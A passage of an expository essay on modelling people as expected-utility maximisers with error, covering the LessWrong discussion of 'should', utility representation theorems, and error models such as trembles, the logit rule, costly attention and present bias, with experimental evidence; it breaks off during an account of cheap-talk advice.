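# Modelling people as utility maximisers with error, and why telling them what they should do can work

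## The claim about "should", and the ideas it rests on

Economists and decision theorists often model a person as pursuing fixed preferences but making mistakes. A utility function represents the preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A separate rule describes how her actual choices stray from the ones that would serve her preferences best. This model makes it puzzling that telling people what they should do ever works. If people do what they most prefer, someone who already prefers the act doesn't need to be told, and someone who prefers a different act seems to have no reason to listen.

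It is often easy to explain why telling someone what she should do works. "You should take the other road" may convey that a bridge is closed, which changes what the listener believes. "You should be in by nine" may be a threat, which changes the consequences of her choices. The hard case is a bare exhortation, which is speech meant to get someone to act that gives her no new information and attaches no reward or penalty.

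Suppose Ana decides at the end of each month whether to save or spend what remains of her pay. In an ordinary month, saving is worth 2 to her and spending is worth 1. In an emergency month, such as one when the boiler has failed, these values are reversed. Ana knows that this month is ordinary, and a friend tells her that she should save. If she reliably does what is worth most to her, she was going to save anyway. So if the remark changes what she does, some part of this description of her is wrong.

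### Three sentences and a comment

One answer comes from an April 2013 exchange on the web forum LessWrong. In *Normativity and Meta-Philosophy*, Wei Dai (2013) asked what the word "should" has in common across its uses, and gave three examples. In the first, someone tells a pebblesorter, an imaginary creature that cares about heaping pebbles in prime numbers, that it should stop building piles of X pebbles because X = Y × Z. In the second, presumably between criminals, the speaker says that "we should kill that police informer" and put the body in the river. The third is advice to "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a closed box and an open box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. To one-box is to take only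 the closed box, and decision theorists still disagree about whether that is rational.

All of these make sense from the right speaker to the right audience, even though no human shares the pebblesorter's values and the remark about the informer is wicked. Wei Dai suggested that a speaker who says "should" is usually calling an act better by some "shared, motivating standard" or method of judging, and that speakers occasionally use the word to instil such a standard in someone open to it, such as a child. This account covers the use of "should" in both morality and decision theory without assuming that all humans share a morality. But the word "motivating" brings back the puzzle of what the sentence adds if the standard already motivates the listener.

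The highest-rated comment under the post, by a reader who signs as cousin_it, takes this up in terms of utility functions. Laid out in steps, cousin_it's argument is this:

1. A sentence with "should" in it, translated into a description of the world, comes out as something like "action A increases the value of utility function U".
2. A consistent maximiser whose utility function is U, and who believes that statement, takes action A.
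3. So an agent of that kind needs no further verbal convincing.
4. People are not consistent maximisers. They run an approximate version of the same mechanism, and words can manipulate it, often in sentences with "should".
5. Therefore the murkiness in the meaning of "should" is proportional to the difference between people and consistent maximisers.

The earlier steps don't justify the word "proportional". They support the weaker claim that merely telling a consistent maximiser what she should do cannot move her if she already holds the relevant belief, so anyone who is moved must depart from the ideal somewhere. It doesn't follow that the people furthest from the ideal respond most to being told what to do. Someone who saves too little because she adds up her bills wrongly may be far from maximising anything, and hearing "you should save" every week may have no effect on her.

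Step 2 also combines three conditions. The utility function has to be the listener's own, she has to believe that the act raises it, and she has to act on that belief. If she lacks the belief, "should" can work as information. If the utility function isn't hers, the speaker is imposing a standard she doesn't hold, as the criminal would be if he made his remark about the informer to an accountant. cousin_it emphasizes the remaining condition, that she acts consistently with her belief, but later in the thread raises the possibility of an agent that is unsure which utility function is its own.

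At the end of the comment, cousin_it wrote that describing a person as a maximiser plus error "may or may not be productive", but gave a reason for doing it anyway: "we have no better theory yet". That seems the right amount of confidence for a few sentences on a forum. Going further requires defining the comment's terms.

### Expected utility, and where the numbers come from

When a person knows what each act will lead to, maximising utility just means taking the act whose outcome has the highest number. Ana, in a month she knows to be ordinary, compares 2 with 1. People usually know less than that. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, works through the decision whether to spend a year living on a boat. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and the chooser thinks the chances are even. A year on a sound boat has utility 200, a year on an unsound one has 20, and staying at home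 has 100 whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of an act is the utility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, all added up:

EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

For the boat this gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for home, so the chooser should go. A consistent maximiser is an agent that always takes the act with the highest expected utility given its beliefs.

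The definition concerns which act the agent takes, not how the agent arrives at it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a musician who would play worse if she tried to compute the expected utility of the next note in mid-performance. Following habit or a rule of thumb can lead to the best act as reliably as calculation, and with less effort. So when Ana saves out of habit in an ordinary month, she has made no error. An error, in this model, is a choice that falls short by the chooser's own utilities and beliefs, however she arrived at it.

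Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, known as the ordinalists, argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, then utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe her tastes, but so do 100, 0 and −8. If that were all choices revealed, we could not rely on expected utility to rank gambles, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can change which gamble has the highest expected utility.

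John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered the ordinalists in 1944 by looking at choices between gambles. In the method *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes, one first assigns arbitrary numbers to two outcomes, say 0 to milk and 1 to tea, then looks for a gamble between them that the person finds exactly as good as coffee for certain. If that gamble is a coin toss, coffee has utility 1/2. If it gives one chance in five of tea and four in five of milk, coffee has utility 1/5. If she likes champagne better than tea, and finds tea for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between milk and champagne, champagne has utility 2.

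This works only for people whose preferences are consistent, which von Neumann and Morgenstern defined with roughly the following conditions. The person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, and her rankings never go in a circle. No outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could balance it. Mixing the same third prize into two gambles, at the same odds, does not reverse her preference between them. She cares about the final odds, not about how many stages the lottery has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

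The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ana's 2 and 1 could as well be 20 and 10, or 102 and 101, as long as the numbers for emergency months change in the same way. So "2 against 1" doesn't mean that saving is twice as good. But the choice of scale doesn't affect how one difference in utility compares with another.

Real people break the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments in which subjects reliably violated the condition about mixing in a third prize, and others which suggest that people's preferences sometimes go in circles. So cousin_it's fourth step, that people are not consistent maximisers, is well supported. But if von Neumann and Morgenstern's method fails for such people, we have to ask in what sense they have a utility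 function to fall short of.

### Two meanings of "utility function"

Decision theorists use "utility function" in two ways. For some, it is a compact summary of a consistent set of choices that an agent makes or is disposed to make. For others, it represents something about the agent's aims, such as the strength of her desires, and she can pursue those aims well or badly. Thoma calls the first view constructivist and the second realist.

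The summary view leaves no room for error. If Ana's choices form a consistent pattern, she maximises her utility function because the theorist built it to fit them. Otherwise, she has no utility function. Either way, it makes little sense to tell her to maximise her utility. If she spends in an ordinary month, the theorist must conclude that spending was worth more to her that month or that she has no utility function. The utility function has to be a goal for us to say that saving was worth 2 to her and spending was worth 1, but she spent. cousin_it needs this goal reading because otherwise the "error" in "maximiser plus error" would refer to nothing.

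The utility function that the theorem derives from someone's choices can differ from what the person wants, even if those choices are perfectly orderly. Meacham and Weisberg point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser, takes a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril but continues to keep her safe. His choices still satisfy every condition of the theorem, which yields the same utility function as before the blow.

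A defender of the summary view can always put more into the utility function. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. A defender could say that these people get a special satisfaction from a large percentage discount, or that everyone who gives in to temptation wanted, for that minute, to give in. But if utility includes every impulse and bias, then "people maximise utility" is true whatever they do, and "utility" no longer means anything like what a person wants.

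Redescribing the options causes a similar problem. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. These preferences seem circular, but his reasons make sense: mountains frighten him, sightseeing bores him, and he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. So "home when the alternative was mountaineering" is a different option for him from "home when the alternative was Rome", and his preferences are not circular after all. Buchak, in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, accepts this treatment of Maurice but warns against allowing it without limit. If a theorist may split options as finely as she likes, she can no longer tell someone who is trying to maximise and making a mistake from someone who is aiming at something else, and a model of error depends on that distinction.

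Buchak's own proposal lies somewhere between the summary and the hidden goal. She considers a person who gets up at seven most days to go for a run but occasionally oversleeps. We would naturally say that this person prefers to exercise in the morning and sometimes fails to. In general, Buchak suggests looking for the consistent set of preferences closest to a person's actual ones, inferring their beliefs and desires from it, and treating whatever doesn't fit as carelessness, confusion or weakness of will. The utility function is then based on the person's behaviour as a whole, so they can still fall short of it on a given day.

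Much depends on what "closest" means. Buchak mentions several possibilities: departing least from the person's actual preferences, keeping the values she would endorse with a clear head, or fitting best with other facts about her, such as what she says. These probably agree for the runner, but they need not for Ana. Suppose she spends in most ordinary months and says every time that she wishes she had saved. If we correct her choices as little as possible, she is a spender who occasionally saves by mistake, but if we go by what she says, she is a saver who usually fails.

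Meacham and Weisberg object to any view of people as approximate maximisers, arguing that rival theories at the same level of abstraction approximate people better. One is prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give unlikely events too much weight. This is a serious objection to expected utility as psychology, but it weakens cousin_it's argument less. That argument requires only that people have aims and sometimes miss them by their own standards, which is common. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the examples of a shopper who forgets the soap and a walker who takes the highway because he didn't think of the nicer path through the park. A further doubt is whether such aims add up to one utility function per person.

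### Describing, prescribing, and saying what someone values

Suppose March was an ordinary month and Ana spent her money. "Ana spent in March" describes a choice, "Ana should have saved in March" prescribes one, and "Saving was worth more to Ana in March" states what she values. In the maximiser-plus-error model, the statement of value is the basis for the prescription and, together with a rule about errors, is supposed to predict the choice. The model is attractive because it uses one statement for both purposes, but someone can accept any one of these sentences about Ana while doubting another.

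Theorists have long kept such questions separate. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky ask how people decide, how rational people should decide, and how to help people who want to be rational but fall short. Buchak separates descriptive theory, which tries to predict choices, from interpretive theory, which tries to recover a person's beliefs and desires. If Ana overspends every December, a descriptive theorist includes the overspending in the model of her preferences, while an interpretive theorist leaves it out and looks for another explanation. Predicting what people choose from what they ought to choose requires an extra hypothesis. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, that hypothesis is that people are largely rational. An error model makes it more precise by specifying how people depart from rationality.

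Philosophers disagree about whether one notion of utility can both explain what people do and define what they should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement, so a person can choose against it. Many economists take preferences to be just choices or dispositions to choose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that treating utilities as psychologically real suits describing behaviour, while the behavioural reading suits giving norms. That is awkward for cousin_it, who uses a single U both to define "should" and to explain what people do. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and sides with the economists even where the aim is to explain choices by beliefs and desires. So the goal reading,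 which the model of error needs, is the majority view among philosophers but is still contested.

The prescription is also limited, because expected utility theory takes a person's ends as given and covers only whether her acts serve them. It can show that killing the informer ranks high by the gang's standard, but it gives no grounds for criticising that standard. In this model, "Ana should save" means that saving does best by Ana's own utilities. A friend who thinks Ana ought to care more about her old age is making a different claim.

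The model is useful to people who want to predict what advice will do. For example, a bank might be deciding whether to send Ana a message at the end of every month that reads "you should save". If she is a consistent maximiser who always knows what kind of month it is, the message will have no effect. If she makes mistakes, the message may help her in ordinary months. But it may also do harm, because a message strong enough to change her mind in an ordinary month might also change it in an emergency, when spending is better.

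The other aims to infer preferences from behaviour. An economist with a year of Ana's statements sees nine months of saving and three of spending. If the economist allows for no errors, the three months of spending must have been emergencies, or Ana's values must have changed and then changed back. If the economist allows for errors, some of the spending months may have been mistakes, and so may some of the saving months. The economist can't tell which from the statements alone, and has to make some assumption about how often Ana goes wrong and whether serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

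## Choosing a model of human error

Suppose Ana spends in about one ordinary month out of four, although saving is worth 2 to her and spending only 1. Several error models could produce that pattern. She may slip at random, or misjudge how good the options are. Her tastes may shift from month to month. She may not bother to find out what kind of month it is, or she may give too much weight to the present. We can tell these explanations apart by raising the stakes, adding an option, or asking her the same question again a minute later. Under some of them she made no mistake, so a friend who says "you should have saved" would not be correcting one.

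### Trembles

In the simplest model, the chooser takes the best option except when her attention lapses. That happens with a fixed probability τ, and she then picks at random. Economists call these lapses trembles. With two options,

P(best option) = (1 − τ) + τ/2 = 1 − τ/2

If Ana picks at random one time in five, she saves in 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90 of ordinary months.

The tremble model is appealing because it needs only a person's ranking of the options, so nobody has to measure how much better saving is than spending. *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) shows that fitting the model to someone's choices means finding the preferences that mispredict the fewest of those choices.

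But a constant tremble makes mistakes equally common on easy and hard questions, and people don't behave like that. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to make ten choices between lotteries. Each question appeared three times, unchanged and without warning, scattered among the others. In three of the questions, one lottery paid at least as much as the other whatever happened. In three more, one lottery was clearly better, and the remaining four had no obvious winner. Someone who errs one time in ten on every question would give inconsistent answers to 27% of them. No more than 6% of the subjects changed their answer on any of the six easy questions, while between 39% and 51% did so on each of the hard ones.

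### Noise and the logit rule

Perhaps Ana misjudges the options instead. Suppose each option seems to her as good as it really is plus some random noise ε, which can be positive or negative, and she takes whichever seems better. She saves when

u(save) + ε(save) > u(spend) + ε(spend)

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Ana now errs only when the noise outweighs the true difference of 1, so her errors become rarer as the difference grows. How fast they do so depends on the distribution of the noise. Economists usually assume either the normal distribution or the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the noise falls below a number x with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). A larger β means less noise. With extreme-value noise, drawn separately for each option, we can get from the inequality to a formula in three steps:

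1. Ana takes the option with the highest u + ε. That is also the option with the lowest e^(−β(u + ε)), which equals e^(−βu) × e^(−βε).
2. If ε follows the extreme-value distribution, then e^(−βε) has the same distribution as the waiting time, in minutes, for an alarm that goes off at random once a minute on average. Multiplying by e^(−βu) gives the waiting time for an alarm that goes off e^(βu) times a minute on average.
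3. So the choice works like a race between alarms, one for each option, and Ana takes the option whose alarm rings first. An alarm that averages three rings a minute beats one that averages a single ring with probability 3/4. In general, an alarm's chance of ringing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

The result is the logit rule, which many researchers in machine learning call Boltzmann rationality:

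P(save) = e^(β·u(save)) / (e^(β·u(save)) + e^(β·u(spend))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·[u(save) − u(spend)]))

β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, Ana is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit, she approaches a consistent maximiser. To see how logit errors differ from trembles, suppose Ana's employer starts topping up her savings, so that saving is worth 4 and the difference between her options rises from 1 to 3.

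| Ana's error model | Chance of saving, difference of 1 | Chance of saving, difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Logit rule, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Random pick one time in five | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the logit rule, the higher stakes remove most of Ana's errors. If she trembles, they make no difference.

The value of β depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. If we write Ana's utilities as 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, β has to fall from 1 to 0.1 to describe the same behaviour. So we can't meaningfully compare Ana's β with her brother's unless we can put their utilities on the same scale.

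In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula without assuming any noise, from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The economist Daniel McFadden and the psychologist John Yellott later proved that independent noise added to utility leads to the logit rule only if the noise follows the extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should follow that distribution. Much of the rule's popularity comes from how easy it is to calculate with.

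The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, comes closer to a mechanism. The chooser receives a stream of noisy signals about which option is better and adds them up until the total crosses a threshold:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α·[u(save) − u(spend)] + ε(t)

Ana saves if X reaches b before it reaches −b. When b is large compared with a single step, her chance of saving follows the logit rule with β = 2αb. In this model, β rises when the signals are clearer or she waits for more of them, and close decisions take longer.

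Many experiments have found that people contradict themselves more often when two gambles have similar expected values, as noise on utility implies. Agranov and Ortoleva suspect that these experiments confused closeness with difficulty, since close questions also tend to be hard. Their own questions separate the two. In one easy question, subjects chose between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18. The expected values differed by half a token, and 6% of subjects changed their answer. On a hard question the expected values differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39% changed their answer. The gap between easy and hard questions remained when Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each subject's attitude to risk and compared expected utilities instead.

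Higher stakes also don't always help people choose well. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457, and giving it is by far your best option, but almost nobody would manage it for £100 or even £1 million. A model with a single β for all of a person's choices treats this as the same sort of problem as choosing between £100 and nothing.

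### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit rule also predicts badly when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally well, so the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The rule now gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, which raises the commuter's chance of taking a bus from 1/2 to 2/3. The sensible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Similarly, if Ana's bank offers a second savings account identical to the first, the rule with β = 1 raises her chance of saving from 0.73 to 0.84.

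The problem arises because the logit rule draws the noise separately for every option, even though a commuter in the mood for a bus is in the mood for either colour. The example is therefore an objection to independent noise, not to noise on utility in general. Anyone who uses the logit rule has to decide what counts as a separate option, and that decision affects every probability.

### Preferences that vary

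A less obvious problem arises with risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard family of utility functions for money,

u(m) = m^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω)

where a larger ω means more aversion to risk (at ω = 1, the logarithm of m takes the formula's place). Without noise, people with ω below 0.19 take the gamble and everyone else takes the $5. One would expect noise to blur this boundary while leaving more cautious people less likely to gamble. Instead, the logit rule with β = 1 gives a chance of gambling of 0.87 at ω = 0 and 0.22 at ω = 0.75, but then 0.33 at ω = 2 and 0.44 at ω = 5. Extremely cautious people come out gambling almost half the time.

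This happens because the utilities in the formula shrink towards zero as ω grows, while the noise stays the same size. Eventually the noise outweighs even a strong preference for the $5. Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect a consistent maximiser's choices, but once we add noise, it changes how often she errs. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with this family of utility functions and one other common family, the same problem affects every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better on every count, whatever the distribution of the independent noise.

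Their remedy is to put the noise in the preference instead of the utility. On each occasion the chooser's risk aversion is ω + ε, and she maximises expected utility with whatever value she has at that moment:

P(gamble) = P(ω + ε < 0.19)

With logistic noise of unit scale, the chances of gambling at the same four values of ω become 0.55, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.01, which now decrease at every step, as they should.

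The choice of model also changes what economists conclude from real data. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment and estimated an average risk aversion of 0.66 with noise on utility and 0.75 with varying preferences. Among the most cautious subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The estimates of impatience were almost the same, at 0.27 and 0.26, so the defect doesn't make noise on utility unsuitable for every use.

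If preferences vary, though, it is unclear whether anyone has made an error. When Ana's liking for spending rises one evening and she spends, she does what she most prefers that evening. A friend who says she should have saved must be appealing to something else, such as her usual preferences. The logit rule raises the same problem, because we can read its ε as either a misjudgement or a passing taste. The formula is the same under both readings, so we can't tell from how often Ana saves which is right.

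A model in which preferences vary still rules out some behaviour. If one option is better under every version of Ana's preferences, she always chooses it. This fits the Los Angeles experiment, where participants were almost never inconsistent on the easy questions. If tastes don't change within a minute, which seems a natural assumption, someone who is asked the same question twice in a row should give the same answer.

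### Costly attention

So far Ana has known what kind of month it is. Suppose now that a large bill may be waiting in a pile of unopened post. In Matějka and McKay's model, she decides what to look at and how carefully, and then takes the option that seems best given what she has learned. To account for the effort of looking, the model subtracts λ times the average fall in her uncertainty from her expected utility. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each possibility.

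If ordinary months and emergencies are equally likely, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. At λ = 1, the effort of finding out for certain would therefore reduce Ana's utility by 0.69. But certainty would raise her expected utility by only 0.5, from 1.5 to 2, so it isn't worth the effort. She does best to look through some of the post and act on her impression, which will sometimes be wrong.

Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

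P(save) = e^((v(save) + a(save))/λ) / (e^((v(save) + a(save))/λ) + e^((v(spend) + a(spend))/λ))

where v is what an option is really worth this month, and a depends on how promising it looked before she opened anything. The exponentials come from the cost of information. Entropy contains logarithms, so at the best strategy the payoff from choosing an option more often in a given month balances λ times the logarithm of how far its probability has moved from its average. Undoing the logarithm gives an exponential. No assumption about extreme-value noise enters at any point.

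When neither option looks better in advance, the a terms cancel and the formula becomes the logit rule with β = 1/λ. With λ = 1 and even odds, Ana saves in 73% of ordinary months, as before. When the odds are uneven, she errs towards the option that is usually right. If 60% of months are ordinary, she saves in 87% of ordinary months but also in 48% of emergencies. If more than about 73% are ordinary, she always saves without opening the post.

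Models in which attention takes effort avoid the problem of the two buses, since a commuter who knows in advance that the buses are equally good ignores the duplicate. These models also allow a new option to make an existing one more popular, because the new option may give people a reason to look more closely. No model of noise on utility or varying preferences can produce this effect.

The model suits choices where the payoffs take work to discover. It is less useful for explaining why someone who already knows everything relevant still chooses badly. Ana's mistakes in this model aren't errors by the standard of her own beliefs, because she does the best she can with what she thought was worth learning. The remedy would be to tell her what is in the post.

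### Systematic bias

Random errors scatter in both directions, but some of Ana's may all go the same way. Economists often model the pull of the present by multiplying everything that comes later by a constant. They usually write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter, so call it k:

value now = u for a payoff today, and k·u/(1 + r)^t for a payoff t periods from now

Here r is ordinary impatience and k lies between 0 and 1. Suppose r is 0, k is 0.4, and Ana enjoys the benefits of spending immediately but those of saving only later. Saving is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her and spending is worth 1, so she spends. But if someone asks her a month in advance, both payoffs lie in the future, so saving is worth 0.8 and spending only 0.4. Each month, then, she plans to save but spends when the day comes. This reversal distinguishes present bias from steady impatience, which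 shrinks both payoffs but never changes their order as the day approaches.

When bias and noise occur together, β no longer measures how well someone serves her own goals. If we put Ana's biased values, 0.8 for saving and 1 for spending, into the logit rule, she saves with probability 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.12 at β = 10. Anything that made her choose more consistently, perhaps a friend's reminder, would make her save less unless it also weakened the bias. This assumes that her real values are 2 for saving and 1 for spending. An economist who takes 0.8 and 1 as her utilities will conclude that she wanted to spend.

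The way someone describes the options can also bias choices. Starmer's (2000) review of theories of choice under risk reports an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described two lotteries by the prize for each colour of marble in a box, and one lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour. All 88 subjects chose the better one. Tversky and Kahneman then merged some colours without changing the chance of any prize. The worse lottery now had two winning colours and one losing colour, while the better one had one winning colour and two losing ones, and 58% of subjects chose the worse lottery. Noise on the utility of the prizes cannot explain this, because the utilities, and therefore the predicted error rate, are the same in both versions.

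People also seem to distort probabilities in a regular way. A formula by the economist Drazen Prelec replaces a probability p with the weight exp(−(−ln p)^c), where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.65, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 99% chance as about 95%. Starmer concludes that models with weights of this general shape predict simple choices between gambles significantly better than expected utility does. These distortions may not be errors, because someone could care about certainty for its own sake.

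### Changing one's answer on purpose

All five models treat inconsistency as unintentional. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by repeating seven of their questions three times in a row, after telling the subjects they would. Tastes had little time to change, and there was nothing new to learn about the lotteries. Yet 71% of the subjects gave different answers to at least one question, again almost always a hard one. In the final questionnaire, most of those who had switched said they had done it deliberately, and many mentioned hedging or diversification. When the experimenters offered to toss a coin between the two lotteries for one token (five cents), 29% accepted at least once.

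An expected utility maximiser would never pay for that coin. The flip's expected utility is halfway between those of the two lotteries, so even without a fee it can't beat the better one. Hedging across the repetitions doesn't help her either, because the experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round. So mixing on purpose may or may not be a mistake. People who do it either have preferences that expected utility doesn't allow, or apply a rule that makes sense for investments but gains them nothing here. In one model of the first kind, the chooser has several utility functions and judges each lottery by whichever gives it the lowest value. Mixing then appeals to her because it protects against the lowest valuation of either lottery.

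With ten times the stakes, half of a new group still switched on a single question repeated three times. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), a theoretical paper on such choices, points to similar patterns in German university admissions, where applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once although only one would count. Many submitted rankings that contradicted each other. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys evidence that people who like to randomise in one domain, such as lotteries, tend to do so in others.

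Researchers still disagree about how much inconsistency is deliberate. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) reproduced the persistent switching and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. Subjects switched when the lotteries' most striking features favoured different choices. But *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney), which reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations, attributes most mixing to random choice and only a small share to a taste for mixtures or an inability to compare the options. Agranov and Ortoleva's conclusion also depends on their assumption that tastes don't change between consecutive questions. If tastes can change within seconds, those changes could explain their results too.

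People's inability to compare some options would matter even if it were uncommon. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look error-prone to an AI system that learns her preferences. She may choose differently each time, and the system would attribute this to mistakes rather than to the absence of a preference.

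### How well the models fit

The best-known test of expected utility plus noise is Orme and Hey's (1994) *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, which asked 80 people to choose between 100 pairs of gambles and repeated the questions several days later. According to Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, Orme and Hey assumed that all the subjects were different and fitted eleven theories of preference to each person separately. For many subjects, they couldn't show that several of the more complicated theories were better than expected utility. This is a respectable result for the simple model, but it doesn't show that expected utility is true of those subjects, because a few hundred noisy choices may be too few to reveal a modest departure from it.

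Other data support expected utility less well. Starmer cites a 1992 study by Lattimore, Baker and Witte in which it was the best model for only about 20% of the subjects, with some form of probability weighting doing better for the rest. Departures from expected utility seem to concentrate in gambles where some outcome is impossible, very unlikely or nearly certain, so an experiment with few such gambles will make the theory look more accurate than it is.

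The error model also affects these verdicts. Carbone and Hey reanalysed the 1994 data, combining nine theories of preference with two theories of error, trembles and normally distributed noise. They fitted every combination to every subject, for each session separately and for both together, 4,320 fits in all. Trembles generally did better in the overall ranking, but which error model fitted better varied from person to person. In the first session, all nine versions with trembles beat all nine with noise for two of the first four subjects, while for another, versions with noise took eight of the top nine places. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for a single best error model for everybody would be seriously misleading.

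The success of trembles in the 1994 data is consistent with their failure in Los Angeles. The 1994 data were used to compare trembles only with noise of a fixed size, and a model can fit better than that and still be wrong. Agranov and Ortoleva asked both obvious and difficult questions, which tests much more directly whether the error rate is constant.

In *Why We Should Not Be Silent About Noise*, Hey (2005) complains that researchers routinely use statistics that presuppose noise without discussing its source, although different assumptions about it justify different analyses. Harrison and Rutström partly address this by combining several theories of preference in one statistical model and estimating how much of the data each accounts for. An economist with only Ana's bank statements can't do much of this. But if the economist can also vary the stakes, repeat a question or add an option,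 the pattern of Ana's answers will narrow down the choice of error model.

| Error model | Data it suits | Data that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trembles | Mistakes are about equally common on all questions | People almost never err on obvious questions but often do on hard ones |
| Noise on utility (logit rule) | Errors become rarer as the utility difference grows, and the options are distinct | Adding a duplicate leaves an option's overall share unchanged, or very cautious people rarely gamble |
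| Varying preferences | Answers change over days or weeks, but people never take an option that is worse on every count | Answers change when the same question comes twice in a row |
| Costly attention | Payoffs take effort to discover, and errors lean towards what is usually best | People who already know the payoffs still choose inconsistently |
| Systematic bias | Errors go in one direction, or depend on timing or wording | Errors scatter evenly in both directions |
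| Deliberate mixing | People pay to randomise or say that they are hedging | People give the same answer whenever they know a question is a repeat |

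## Working out how words can change a choice

Under any of the error models, Ana's chance of saving depends on what she believes, how much she values her options, and how she errs. A remark can change her choice only by changing one of these. According to Kamenica (2019), most of economics assumes that behaviour depends on preferences, technology and information, so the only ways to influence someone are to give her an incentive, make the act easier, or give her information. Telling Ana that she should save, with nothing added, does none of these.

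### A listener who makes no errors

If Ana never errs and knows what kind of month it is, her friend can't change her choice by telling her "you should save", because his words don't change what her options are worth. She still saves in an ordinary month and spends in an emergency, even if he repeats himself or raises his voice.

A tie is an exception. When two options are worth exactly the same to a consistent maximiser, she can take either, so she may as well do what her friend suggests. Ties rarely arise by chance, but a speaker who controls what the maximiser learns can sometimes create one.

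Information can move her much more easily. Suppose Ana hasn't opened her post and thinks that the month is ordinary with probability p. The expected utilities are

EU(save) = 2p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + p

EU(spend) = 1·p + 2·(1 − p) = 2 − p

so she saves if p is above 1/2. At p = 0.4 she spends. If a friend who has read the post and wants what is best for her says "you should save", she concludes that no large bill has come, p rises to 1, and she saves. The friend used the same words as before, but this time they told her something about the world. How much she should believe depends on what he wants.

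### Advice from an interested speaker

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and the listener can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a rational listener can learn from such messages when the speaker knows more than the listener but wants something slightly different.

Suppose Ana gets a bonus and wants to save the right share of it. She has no idea what that share is, so every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An adviser at her bank knows the figure, but he would like her to save 10 percentage points more than is best for her. Each of them wants her to end up as close as possible to the share they favour, and the loss grows with the square of the gap. The adviser can't credibly give her a precise figure, but he can credibly say something vague:

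1. If Ana took his figures at face value, he would add 10 points to the truth. Knowing this, she would subtract 10, so he would add 20, and so on. No exact figure is believable.
2. Suppose instead that he says "save a little" when the right share is below 30% and "save a lot" when it is above. Ana's best response is to save the middle of the range, which is 15% after the first message and 65% after the second.
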